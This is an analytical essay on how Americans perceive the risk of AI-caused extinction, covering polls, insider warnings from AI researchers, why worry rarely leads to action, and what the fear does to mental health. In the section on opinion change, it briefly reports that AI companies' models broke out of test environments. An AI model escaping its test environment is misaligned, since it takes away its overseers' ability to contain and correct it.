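People can agree with a statement in a poll without having thought about it before, and may never think about it again. Suppose two men tell a pollster that the dam above their town is somewhat likely to fail. One has bought flood insurance and goes to council meetings about repairs. The other answered in a few seconds because the dam looks old. They count the same in the poll, but only the first man's belief guides what he does.

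One way to tell a sincere belief in catastrophe from a shallow one is to ask what else worries the person, since someone who expects a catastrophe should rank it above ordinary problems. Another is to look at how much money or time they have spent on the problem. The most demanding test is whether they have changed a plan, such as where to live. A sincere believer can fail the last two tests if nothing they could do would help, so inaction alone doesn't prove that a belief is shallow.

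### The warnings and the response

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems.

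Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, the figure Gold later objected to. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. The day after the resignation, Scribner (2026) explained the feared scenarios to Axios readers in *Here's how AI could kill us all* and said there is no scientific way to work out the odds. He quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the odds at 10–20% but calls all such figures wild guesses.

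*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, covers the rest of the month. On 12 September Coxon told the BBC that some of his former colleagues were making contingency plans and had looked at rural property. The same day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on companies to deliberately pace the growth of AI's abilities. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk each supported it. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced models.

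These people did not all endorse the same claim. A chief executive can support a slower pace without accepting Hubinger's estimate. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, which includes outcomes short of human extinction.

Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called Terminator scenarios a distraction from real problems. President Trump said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction but was worried about losing the race to develop AI. He later called fears of extinction a hoax. Other sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking about danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

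Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and the facts mostly support him. He gave up his job, and Hubinger made the company look bad by admitting that it had no plan. So both men probably meant what they said. Their sincerity doesn't make the 10% figure accurate, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments.

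### What Americans told pollsters

The share of Americans who appear to fear extinction depends heavily on the question asked. YouGov (2025) asked about extinction in a poll for Yahoo almost a year before the warnings, and The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll from three months before them. Public First ran a poll for Politico within a week of Coxon's resignation, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out at the end of that month.

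| Poll | What it asked | Sample and date | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point | 1,770 adults, 23–27 October 2025 | 20% very likely, 34% somewhat likely |
| The Argument | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 3,008 registered voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 27% likely |
| Public First for Politico | How large the risk is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
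| Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned people are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Adults nationally, released 30 September 2026 | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

The 63% in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) comes from the Politico poll. Landymore's title, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), makes a stronger claim. But 26 of the 63 points come from people who saw a "moderate" risk, which is too mild to call terror. Quinnipiac's question sets an even lower bar, since someone can be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival while thinking it very unlikely.

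The 17% who said "almost certain" can't mean what a forecaster would mean by it. Only nine of the 59 AI safety leaders surveyed in February, or 15%, put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at 70% or more. The public is unlikely to contain a larger share of convinced pessimists than a meeting of people who work on preventing the disaster. Some of the 17% were probably expressing dislike of AI, or a general feeling that the world is going wrong.

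Other answers in the Yahoo survey support the same conclusion. 61% thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24% must have said both. More people expected AI to destroy humanity (53%, after rounding) than expected it to have a mostly negative effect on humanity (47%). Only 32% expected a mostly negative effect on their own lives, but that could be consistent with expecting AI to destroy humanity in the distant future.

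### Did the warnings change opinion?

SmarterArticles says belief rose "on cue" in September. The 53% it had earlier cited from the Yahoo survey can't be compared with Politico's 63%, because the questions differ and Politico's offered "moderate" as an answer. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare.

The best available data over time come from a YouGov question about how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults surveyed were very or somewhat concerned. The figure had fallen to 36% by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, but it was back to 45% in a survey from 31 March to 2 April (YouGov, 2026). So concern about extinction was no higher five months before Coxon resigned than three years earlier.

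YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023. Concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44% over the same period. The rise among liberals could have happened at any point in those three years, so it can't be credited to Coxon and Hubinger. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments, which would have worried people anyway.

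Quinnipiac asked Americans both before and after the warnings whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September 53% thought it would, little changed from March. The question was not about extinction. The warnings may have raised fear of extinction somewhat, but no published comparison isolates their effect.

### An audience at Harvard

A talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 offers a cleaner before-and-after comparison, on a much smaller scale. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the same survey before and after.

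*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The median makes the change look larger than it was, because attendees chose from seven ranges and the median could only move from the middle of one to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. Attendees had also been told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which should have raised all the estimates.

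The audience was unusual, with a starting median of 50%. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70% of American voters had agreed with the same statement, and in 2024 only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had.

The size of the shift is also hard to generalise because the audience chose to attend. They may have been easier to persuade than people who didn't, but those who already put the risk at 90% couldn't raise their estimate much. Another 40 attendees answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results from people who answered both surveys overstate the effect.

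After the talk, 85% strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority, up from 73%. The survey had no question about whether respondents intended to act on it, and nobody followed up with the audience to see whether the new opinions lasted.

### What people did

In spring 2026, YouGov asked Americans about 16 possible harms from AI, and human extinction worried the fewest people. Only 18% were very concerned about it, compared with 63% for deepfakes and 45% for job losses.

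The Argument's poll allows a more direct check because the same voters answered questions about extinction and about their two most important issues. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. That leaves about 2% who did both, or around 7% of those who expected extinction. Among the other voters, about 5% named AI. The figures are rounded so coarsely that the two shares could be the same. Voters who expected AI to cause human extinction were therefore barely more likely than other voters, if at all, to treat AI as a leading political issue.

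Voters do care about AI for other reasons. In polling by Blue Rose Research, they saw it as a risk to the economy, and it ranked above guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*.

Protests about AI safety were small before Coxon resigned. SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people marched past AI companies' London offices on 28 February 2026, in what the campaign group PauseAI called the largest protest yet on the issue. That was six months before his resignation, so it doesn't show how people responded to him.

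The November elections are a better test, since they came two months after the warnings. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The news site Transformer judged that AI seemed to have decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures, though campaign groups that favour AI safety did well. Voters chose to restrict data centres almost everywhere those local measures were held, but opponents of the centres complained mainly about bills, water and pollution.

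Insiders made the clearest changes of plan. Coxon gave up his career, and some of his colleagues were apparently looking at houses in the countryside. Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon about the danger, stayed at Anthropic. Both men may well be acting on their beliefs, since someone who thinks he can make AI safer from inside a company has a reason to stay.

For the same reason, the public's continued use of chatbots is weak evidence that people disbelieve the warnings. Giving up chatbots would not noticeably reduce the risk, and 85% of people who have used them find them helpful. The hypothetical reader in SmarterArticles who hears Hubinger's warning and asks a chatbot to draft an email within the hour may still believe the warning. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

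### Why worry led to so little action

The most likely explanation for most people is that the belief is shallow. That would account for the contradictory answers in the Yahoo survey and the low priority voters give the issue, and the larger figures in the other two polls don't contradict it. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they don't see AI affecting their own lives. The wording of the questions also explains part of the gap. Someone who sees a moderate risk of disaster "someday", and wants the government to deal with it, has no obvious reason to march this year.

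Helplessness could also keep sincerely frightened people from acting, and therapists' reports from autumn 2026 suggest that some people are sincerely frightened. But even someone who feels powerless can easily name AI as a top issue in a poll, and hardly anyone who expected extinction did so. Some of them may avoid thinking about the subject because it frightens them, and they would give the same answers as people who are indifferent.

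In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only about half of Politico's respondents thought the leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say. This distrust doesn't explain the gap well, because people who dismissed the warnings should also have told pollsters that the risk was low. Distrust may instead affect what people are afraid of. Some 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. A campaign against runaway superintelligence may therefore fail to appeal to many people who say they fear for humanity's survival.

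Having no obvious way to act probably matters most for the minority who are seriously worried. Many people favour restrictions when pollsters propose them. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. In September, a voter who wanted such restrictions could write to a member of Congress or look for a small protest. The data centre measures gave people something concrete to vote on, and they did, although mostly for other reasons.

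A pollster could test this explanation by offering respondents an easy action, such as sending a prepared message to their representative about a particular bill. If those who expect extinction took that action much more often than other respondents, a lack of opportunities would explain much of the gap. If they didn't, that would suggest they don't hold the belief deeply.

Weakly held opinions can still become strong quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* gave little sign of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans in 2022.

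## What the belief does to mood and health, and what helps

Most people who tell pollsters that AI may end humanity seem to go about their lives much as before. A minority find the belief hard to live with. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* quotes members of PauseAI's online chat group who reported months of grief, half a year of panic, and trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating. Nobody knows how common this distress is, because researchers have hardly begun to measure it.

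### Worry, dread, grief and illness

Worry means thinking repeatedly about what might go wrong, as when a programmer lies awake working out how old her children will be in 2032. Dread is a heavier sense that something terrible is coming, and people can feel it without any particular thought. Cleveland Clinic uses "existential dread" for the anxious feelings about the future that come with an existential crisis, when a big change or a loss makes someone question where their life is going.

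People can also grieve for something they haven't lost yet, such as the adult life a parent fears a child will never have. Guilt is common among people who think they could help. Someone who believes that every month counts may feel she has no right to a weekend at the beach. Others feel numb. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 30% and notice no emotion, perhaps because she is protecting herself, or because people find it hard to feel much about something they have never experienced.

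None of these feelings is an illness. Doctors diagnose generalised anxiety disorder when someone worries excessively on most days for at least six months, can't control the worry, and has symptoms such as poor sleep that interfere with daily life. They diagnose depression when symptoms last at least two weeks and include low mood or a loss of interest in nearly everything. *‘I think I have AI anxiety’* (Blashki, 2026) describes a patient who was persistently uneasy about AI but had neither panic attacks nor clinical anxiety.

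The word "excessively" is hard to apply because a doctor who thinks AI is harmless will find almost any fear of extinction excessive, while one who puts the risk at 20% will not. The other criteria don't depend on anyone's view of AI. If two people both put the risk at 20%, but one thinks about it for an hour a week and the other has stopped sleeping and can't work, only the second is likely to need treatment.

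### Other fears with the same name

Surveys of "AI anxiety" mostly measure something other than fear of extinction. The psychologist Elaine Ryan, quoted in Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness*, hears from people who wonder what they can offer that AI can't. They expect to survive but fear that nobody will need them. *Fear of missing out on AI is linked to anxiety and depression* (Petrova, 2026) covers people who fear being left behind by a technology others are using, which is nearly the opposite of wanting it stopped.

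Clinicians writing in The New York Times describe patients with delusions linked to chatbots. These patients believed that someone was watching them or that they had a special mission, and their beliefs became more rigid after hours of conversation with a chatbot. The chatbots often treated the belief as plausible and explored it. Fear of extinction differs from these delusions because many well-informed people share it and most people who have it can say what would change their minds. A person can have both, though, and a frightened person who spends every night asking a chatbot whether the world is ending could become more frightened.

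One fear can also lead to another. A content writer who posted about her fears on the Effective Altruism Forum first worried that a chatbot would take her job. She read more to reassure herself, came across warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and then Eliezer Yudkowsky, and was soon spending her spare time looking up strangers' estimates of when everyone would die.

The most widely used questionnaire for anxiety about AI is the AI Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang developed in 2019. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of music students, describes the 21 statements in the full version: eight about learning to use AI, six about losing one's job, four about wider risks from the technology, and three about humanlike machines. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7, so totals range from 21 to 147.

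Suppose a woman is terrified of extinction but likes using AI and has a secure job. She gives the highest rating to all seven statements about risks and humanlike machines, and the lowest to the other 14:

7 × 7 + 14 × 1 = 63

A man who dislikes learning new software and expects to be replaced, but has never thought about extinction, does the reverse:

7 × 1 + 14 × 7 = 105

On this scale, he counts as far more anxious about AI than she does, and her score is below the midpoint of 84. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* combines results from studies that used the scale, so it can't show how many nurses and doctors fear for humanity's survival.

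Newer instruments have the same problem. *Scale Development and Predictors of Fears Towards GenAI* (2026) combines job losses, inequality and the loss of human autonomy into a single score. The therapy company Thriveworks reports that one in four Americans is anxious about AI, but it lists job security, privacy, climate change and existential dread among the fears that this anxiety may represent, and the figure doesn't show how many people have each one. The American Psychiatric Association's *Annual Mental Health Poll Finds Americans Anxious About Current Events* (2026) reports more anxiety about emerging technology than a year earlier, but that anxiety could be about anything from deepfakes to superintelligence. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* uses a standard measure of depression in a sample of 20,847 people, but it compares them by how much they use AI, not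 by what they fear from it.

### The direct evidence

Most of the evidence about fear of extinction itself comes from first-person accounts that people in the effective altruism and AI safety communities have posted over several years. One parent writes that she can live normally for weeks and then be overcome by the thought that her son might not grow up. She compares it to crossing a very high glass bridge and sometimes looking down. One of her friends had a couple of months of low mood when AI progress sped up, another cries occasionally, and a third stays calm by assuming that "we will win". Several people say they feel lonely because their families find the subject ridiculous.

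Such accounts are good evidence that these reactions occur, and the only evidence of what the fear feels like. They can't show how common the fear is, because they leave out most people who feel nothing in particular and those too ill to write.

A psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety has described recurring patterns in anonymised cases. One client stopped seeing the point of his work, and even of exercise, because he believed AI would soon either kill everyone or solve every problem. Another became more anxious when her previous therapist treated her fear as irrational. An undergraduate worked without rest until he burned out. A graduate applied to many safety organisations, was turned down by all of them, and took a job he didn't care about.

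A therapist sees many patients, so this account deserves more weight than one person's story. But the therapist gave no numbers and altered the cases to protect people's privacy. Some of the patterns, such as overwork and repeated rejection, also have little to do with extinction. AI safety is a small and very competitive field, and young people who want to become actors or professional athletes have the same problems.

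Therapists outside the field began reporting similar worries in the weeks after the September 2026 warnings. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) cites Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist, who told a reporter that fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day, even with clients outside the technology industry, and that she had never seen an existential threat like it in her career. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, speaks of "techistential dread", but his term also covers the fear that a new technology will reduce people's opportunities. These reports don't count patients or compare numbers with an earlier year, and Silicon Valley is where one would most expect clients to talk about AI.

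Clinical reports can also mislead because depression is common. In 2021 about 8% of American adults had an episode of major depression, according to the National Institute of Mental Health, and the rate was more than twice as high among those aged 18 to 25. Out of 1,000 people working on AI safety, we would expect at least 80 to become depressed in a year even if their work had no effect on them. Many of the 80 would talk to a therapist about AI, because they think about it all day. Therapists would see a lot of depressed people who expected a catastrophe, and could easily conclude that the expectation had caused the depression.

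*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) reported that, of 300 people surveyed in Saudi Arabia, 96% had a fear of death related to AI and 93% had anxiety about meaninglessness. The survey used an established questionnaire on existential anxiety, with the words "in terms of recent artificial intelligence development" added before each statement. Nobody has shown that the questionnaire is still valid with that addition, so the results are not conclusive.

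The answers suggest that it doesn't. Of the 300 respondents, 143 had not heard of recent developments such as ChatGPT, yet 271 agreed that they often thought about death and that this made them anxious. At least 114 people, more than a third of the sample, must therefore have reported anxiety about developments they hadn't heard of. Also, 82% said no to the statement "I know life has meaning", which is hard to believe of any population. Respondents probably ignored the added words or misunderstood the questions, which were in English, so the figures are not evidence about fear of extinction. The researchers also recruited through social media and excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental disorder.

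Other researchers have come closer to the subject without measuring illness. In June 2023 the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked 402 Americans whether they agreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that most disagreed. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, asked 159 people about the point at which AI surpasses humans, but their aim was to explain attitudes to AI. A recent survey of 1,151 adults did treat fear of a machine revolt as one of nine separate kinds of anxiety, but a high fear score is not a diagnosis.

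No study appears to have measured fear of extinction by AI with a validated scale and related it to clinical anxiety or depression. Nobody has measured how many people are ill because of this fear, whether people with a high P(doom) are depressed more often than similar people with a low one, or whether distress grows as timelines get shorter. There are no such figures even for AI safety staff. Comparing depression rates would take a fairly large study. If 8% of comparable people are depressed in a given year, a researcher would need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 12% among believers.

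### Climate change and nuclear war

People have lived with the fear of global disaster before. Hsiung's *The AI Pandemic* quotes a conference announcement whose organisers think global anxiety has moved over 50 years from nuclear war to climate change to AI. Hale and Raney's *AI has sparked anxiety* (2026) looks to earlier generations for ways to manage that anxiety. Psychologists have studied fears of nuclear war and climate change in far more detail than fear of AI.

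The best-known study of climate anxiety is a 2021 survey by Caroline Hickman and colleagues of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, with 1,000 in each of ten countries. Of the respondents, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 84% were at least moderately worried. More than half agreed that humanity is doomed. About 45% said their feelings about the climate negatively affected their daily life, ranging from roughly a quarter in the United States to about three quarters in the Philippines.

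The last figure is the most relevant to health, but it doesn't mean that 45% were ill. Respondents counted if their feelings affected at least one item on a list that included sleep, schoolwork, relationships and having fun. Hickman and colleagues didn't use a clinical measure of anxiety or depression, and they recruited from online panels. The survey also can't show whether worry about the climate made people's lives worse or whether people whose lives were going badly worried more. In the Philippines, some respondents may have been thinking of typhoons they had lived through.

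Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) looked directly at mental wellbeing in more than 12,000 people, mostly students, from 32 countries. In 31 of those countries, people with more climate anxiety had lower wellbeing. But the researchers surveyed people only once, so they couldn't tell whether the anxiety or the low wellbeing came first either.

Longer studies give somewhat better evidence on whether climate worry harms mental health. In Australia, Emma Sciberras and Julian Fernando (2022) followed about 2,200 young people from age 10 or 11 to age 18 or 19. The 13% who were very worried about climate change throughout had more symptoms of depression at the end than those with steady, moderate worry. Those whose worry grew over the eight years did not have more mental health problems in general. If learning about climate change were enough to make young people ill, this group should have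 had more problems too. The result fits better with the idea that some children worry a great deal about everything, though years of fear could also do harm that more recent fear doesn't.

Fear of nuclear war rose quickly around 1980. In a yearly survey of American high school seniors, the share who often worried about nuclear war rose from about 7% in 1976 to about 31% in 1982. Other surveys from the period are less reliable, because the researchers often opposed nuclear weapons, asked leading questions and surveyed whichever schools agreed to take part. The psychiatrist Robert Coles, who interviewed children at length, found the fear mainly among those whose well-off parents were active in the movement against nuclear weapons.

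The most useful result comes from a later Finnish study by Kari Poikolainen and colleagues (2004), who questioned high-school students just before the Gulf War of 1991 and contacted them again five years later. Students who had often been afraid of nuclear war had about twice the odds of a common mental disorder, such as depression or anxiety, after the researchers adjusted for several other risk factors. The fear came before the illness, but an anxious temperament could have caused both, and the researchers could adjust only for what they had measured.

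If fear of AI works like fear of climate change, many people would worry, far fewer would become ill, and many of those who became ill would already have been anxious. The comparison may not hold, though, because climate change is already happening, its effects come gradually, scientists agree on its cause, and few of them expect it to kill everyone. People who fear AI face expert estimates that differ by a factor of 100 or more, and forecasts that may move by years after a single report. The content writer on the Effective Altruism Forum compared this to getting diagnoses from 30 different doctors.

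Nuclear war is closer to the AI case in its suddenness and scale. But the bombs already existed and two had destroyed cities, so people could see the danger without following an argument with six premises. Millions of people shared a teenager's fear of nuclear war in 1982, while many people who fear AI know nobody else who does. Nuclear war also had no expected date. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of superintelligence by 2030 can count the years, as a patient with a serious illness might, although the patient expects the rest of the world to go on. Some people also expect the AI systems they fear to bring benefits such as cures for most diseases, which neither nuclear weapons nor a warmer climate offered.

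### Does distress lead to the belief?

*Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), an essay by a long-standing member of the rationalist community who writes as Valentine, argues that some people were in distress long before they heard of AI. In Valentine's example, an infant whom nobody comforts never gets over the pain, and it affects how they see the world as an adult. Such a person finds a real danger and unknowingly uses it to express the old pain. When others agree that the danger is horrifying, the person feels heard for a moment but not comforted, so they have to describe something worse the next time. A group of such people would keep finding new reasons for alarm.

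Valentine doesn't claim to have shown this, and grants that the danger from AI is real and that the theory may be wrong. Valentine also grants that people who are confident in their view of AI have good reason to ignore a suggestion that is so hard to refute. It is hard to refute because anyone who objects that the danger is real can be told that a traumatised person would say the same.

The opposite view is that distress is a fitting response to evidence. A parent who learns that a child has a 10% chance of dying from an illness will be upset, and nobody would attribute this to the parent's own infancy. On this view, a lack of distress needs explaining when someone believes in a 10% risk of extinction.

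There is some evidence that the belief affects mood and some that mood affects the belief. Guingrich and Graziano found that lonelier and more neurotic people (those more prone to anxiety and low mood) had darker views of AI. Thriveworks notes that depression and anxiety can make people more open to existential dread, because they bring habits of catastrophic thinking. In a 1983 experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, people who read a sad newspaper story about a death then gave higher estimates of the number of deaths from many causes, including some unrelated to the story. A low mood can therefore raise estimates of risk, at least briefly.

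But the friend's mood dropped for two months after AI progress sped up, and the content writer could name the interviews that frightened her. She also said she had always been prone to existential anxiety. In her case both accounts are probably right, since anxious people may look for bad news, and bad news makes them more anxious.

To separate the two effects, a researcher could measure people's distress and their P(doom) every few months, starting with people who had never thought about the subject. In the simplest model:

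later distress = a × earlier distress + b × earlier P(doom)

later P(doom) = c × earlier P(doom) + d × earlier distress

If the belief causes distress, b should be above zero, and if distress leads people to the belief, d should be above zero. Both could be true. The researcher would also have to separate lasting differences between people from changes within one person, because data from someone who is always gloomy and always pessimistic about AI can't show which came first.

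A surprise would be a good test of whether shorter timelines cause distress. METR's report in November 2026 led many forecasters to expect superintelligence years sooner, and their forecasts changed at the same time regardless of their childhoods. Surveying the mood of AI safety researchers in October and again after the report could have shown whether those who changed their forecasts the most also became the most distressed.

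An experiment would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could recruit 400 distressed people who believe the risk is high, and randomly offer half of them an effective treatment for depression that doesn't involve discussing AI. If the treated group's median P(doom) fell from 30% to 15% while the other group's stayed at 30%, distress was sustaining the belief. If the treated group felt better but their median stayed at 30%, it wasn't. To test whether the belief affects mood, researchers could randomly give people reassuring or worrying evidence and then track their mood, though it would be hard to justify frightening people who are already unwell.

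Neither result would bear on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A woman with severe health anxiety may find a lump only because she checks every day, but she still needs a scan to find out whether it is cancer, and so does a man who calmly ignores a lump. The risk from AI depends on what the systems will do and whether people can control them, not on the childhoods of the people who worry about it.

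If researchers gave higher estimates only because they were depressed, people who defer to them would be right to discount those estimates somewhat. The same would hold for people whose cheerfulness made them complacent. Nobody has measured either effect.

### The charge that warnings breed despair

Yann LeCun and François Chollet, then leading AI researchers at Meta and Google, were responding to messages from PauseAI's chat group. LeCun wrote that prophecies of doom make people feel helpless, so they get depressed and give up instead of looking for solutions. Chollet said that believers in an AI apocalypse and believers in an AI paradise form similar cults. He said he sometimes hears from people so sure they will be dead in 10 to 20 years that they have stopped planning for the long term.

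LeCun's position is more moderate than the word "cult" suggests. He accepts that a frightening risk can still be real and that fear can focus effort on solutions, but he objects to a message that leaves people no way out. He thinks people who know technology look for technical fixes, while others feel powerless or turn to demands he considers impractical, such as halting progress.

The Decoder's evidence is a handful of messages and Chollet's recollection of some conversations. The messages seem sincere, but they came from people who had joined a campaign. They were frightened, but at least some of them had taken action rather than given up. One member reminded the others that experts are often wrong. The user who collected the messages chose them to make a point and accepted that not everyone in the group was affected in the same way.

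Research on other threats gives mixed support. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 127 papers, with about 27,000 participants, on messages meant to frighten people into acting. On average the messages worked, with a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired. Messages that also told people what they could do worked better. In the study of 32 countries, climate anxiety was associated with environmentally friendly behaviour in 24 countries, but with activism in only 12.

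This counts against the claim that fear generally makes people give up. But most of the messages in those studies were about things a person can do alone, such as getting vaccinated or quitting smoking. A reader who learns that a company may build superintelligence by 2028 has no comparable step to take. A person can also march against AI and still be unable to sleep, but the researchers measured what people did and seldom asked whether they were miserable afterwards.

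The charge is most convincing against warnings that offer almost no hope, such as Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" essay. It is much weaker against someone like Coxon, who thinks the outcome depends on what companies and governments do next. In both cases, the charge concerns how to talk about the risk. If the risk is 10%, keeping quiet about it would spare some people a good deal of distress but make the risk harder to reduce. Doctors face the same choice with bad diagnoses. They used to hide many of them, but now they generally tell the patient and try to be kind and explain what can be done.

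### What helps

Nobody appears to have run a trial of any treatment for fear of extinction by AI. The advice people give each other comes from experience, and the best available way to test it is to look at trials with people who had other fears.

Therapists often recommend challenging negative thoughts, keeping a journal and spending time on human experiences (Thriveworks, *Survey*, 2026). Challenging the thought helps with some fears. In a British trial, Peter Tyrer and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 444 hospital patients with severe health anxiety to standard care or to five to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to question their fears and stop constantly checking their bodies. A year later, 14% of the therapy group had normal levels of health anxiety, compared with 7% of the standard care group.

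Most of those patients were wrong about how ill they were. A therapist can't show a client that AI won't kill everyone, and trying to may do harm, as with the client who felt that even a professional didn't understand her. Cancer survivors who fear that their cancer will return are a closer match, because their fear may be correct. Phyllis Butow and colleagues (2017) studied 222 survivors and compared relaxation training with a second treatment, which reduced fear more. In the second treatment, therapists didn't argue about the odds of the cancer coming back. They taught people to notice worries without following each one, to check for symptoms only as often as their doctors advised, and to spend their time on what mattered to them.

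Such treatments help, but only a little. When Nina Tauber and colleagues (2019) combined the controlled trials on fear of recurrence, the average benefit was about a third of a standard deviation. The typical treated patient ended up less afraid than about 63% of untreated patients, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. Gary Rodin and colleagues (2018) tested a few sessions of therapy about living with the disease in 305 people with advanced cancer, many of whom were going to die of it. The therapy still reduced their symptoms of depression slightly, which suggests that therapy can help even when the patient's forecast is accurate.

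At least one small trial has tested a treatment for climate distress. Lindhe and colleagues (2023) offered online therapy to half of a group of 60 people in Sweden and put the other half on a waiting list. Depression and stress fell more in the treated half, though some of that difference may come from the disappointment of having to wait.

These trials suggest how a therapist might work with someone who expects an AI catastrophe. The therapist can leave the client's 20% estimate alone and question beliefs that don't follow from it, such as "so nothing I do matters" and "if I stop reading the news, I'm letting everyone down." A doctor can treat depression or an anxiety disorder in the usual way, whatever the patient thinks about AI. Anyone who is thinking about suicide needs help straight away.

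Limiting exposure is the easiest advice to follow, and the evidence for it is fair. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Alison Holman and colleagues found that people who had followed the news for six or more hours a day in the following week reported more acute stress than people who had been at the scene, though the most distressed people may have chosen to keep watching. In a trial by Jeffrey Lambert and colleagues (2022), 154 people either took a week off social media or carried on as usual. Those who took a break reported better wellbeing and less anxiety and depression, but they knew which group they were in, and the trial lasted only a week. Limiting AI news also has little downside, because someone who isn't a forecaster will make much the same decisions whether they check the latest timelines every hour or every three months.

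Nearly everyone who has written about the fear values company. The parent who feared for her son published her account partly so that others would feel less alone. Another parent with the same fear replied with how they cope, and a third reader thanked them. Valentine recalls explaining humanity's problems to someone at a retreat who didn't follow the argument but noticed that Valentine was upset and offered a hug. Valentine wept and felt better. A friend can help without having an opinion about AI. But a group that talks only about doom may make things worse. If Valentine's theory is even partly right, the fear grows when people agree with each other about how bad things are. No trial has compared the effects of these two kinds of company.

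Many people in the field say that doing something about the risk helped them most. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022) found some support for this in a survey of 284 American students and other young adults. Climate anxiety was linked to symptoms of depression among those who took no part in collective action, and much less so among those who did. Individual action, such as recycling, made no such difference. The study can't rule out that depressed people don't join groups. Matthew Billet, a psychologist who studies apocalyptic beliefs, told DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe they have a personal part to play and that a utopia will follow. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that nearly a third of the 1,409 people in an American survey by Billet and colleagues expected the world to end in their lifetime. Most of them are presumably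 not ill. People's mood may depend as much on what they expect to happen afterwards, and whether they feel useful in the meantime, as on when they expect the end to come.

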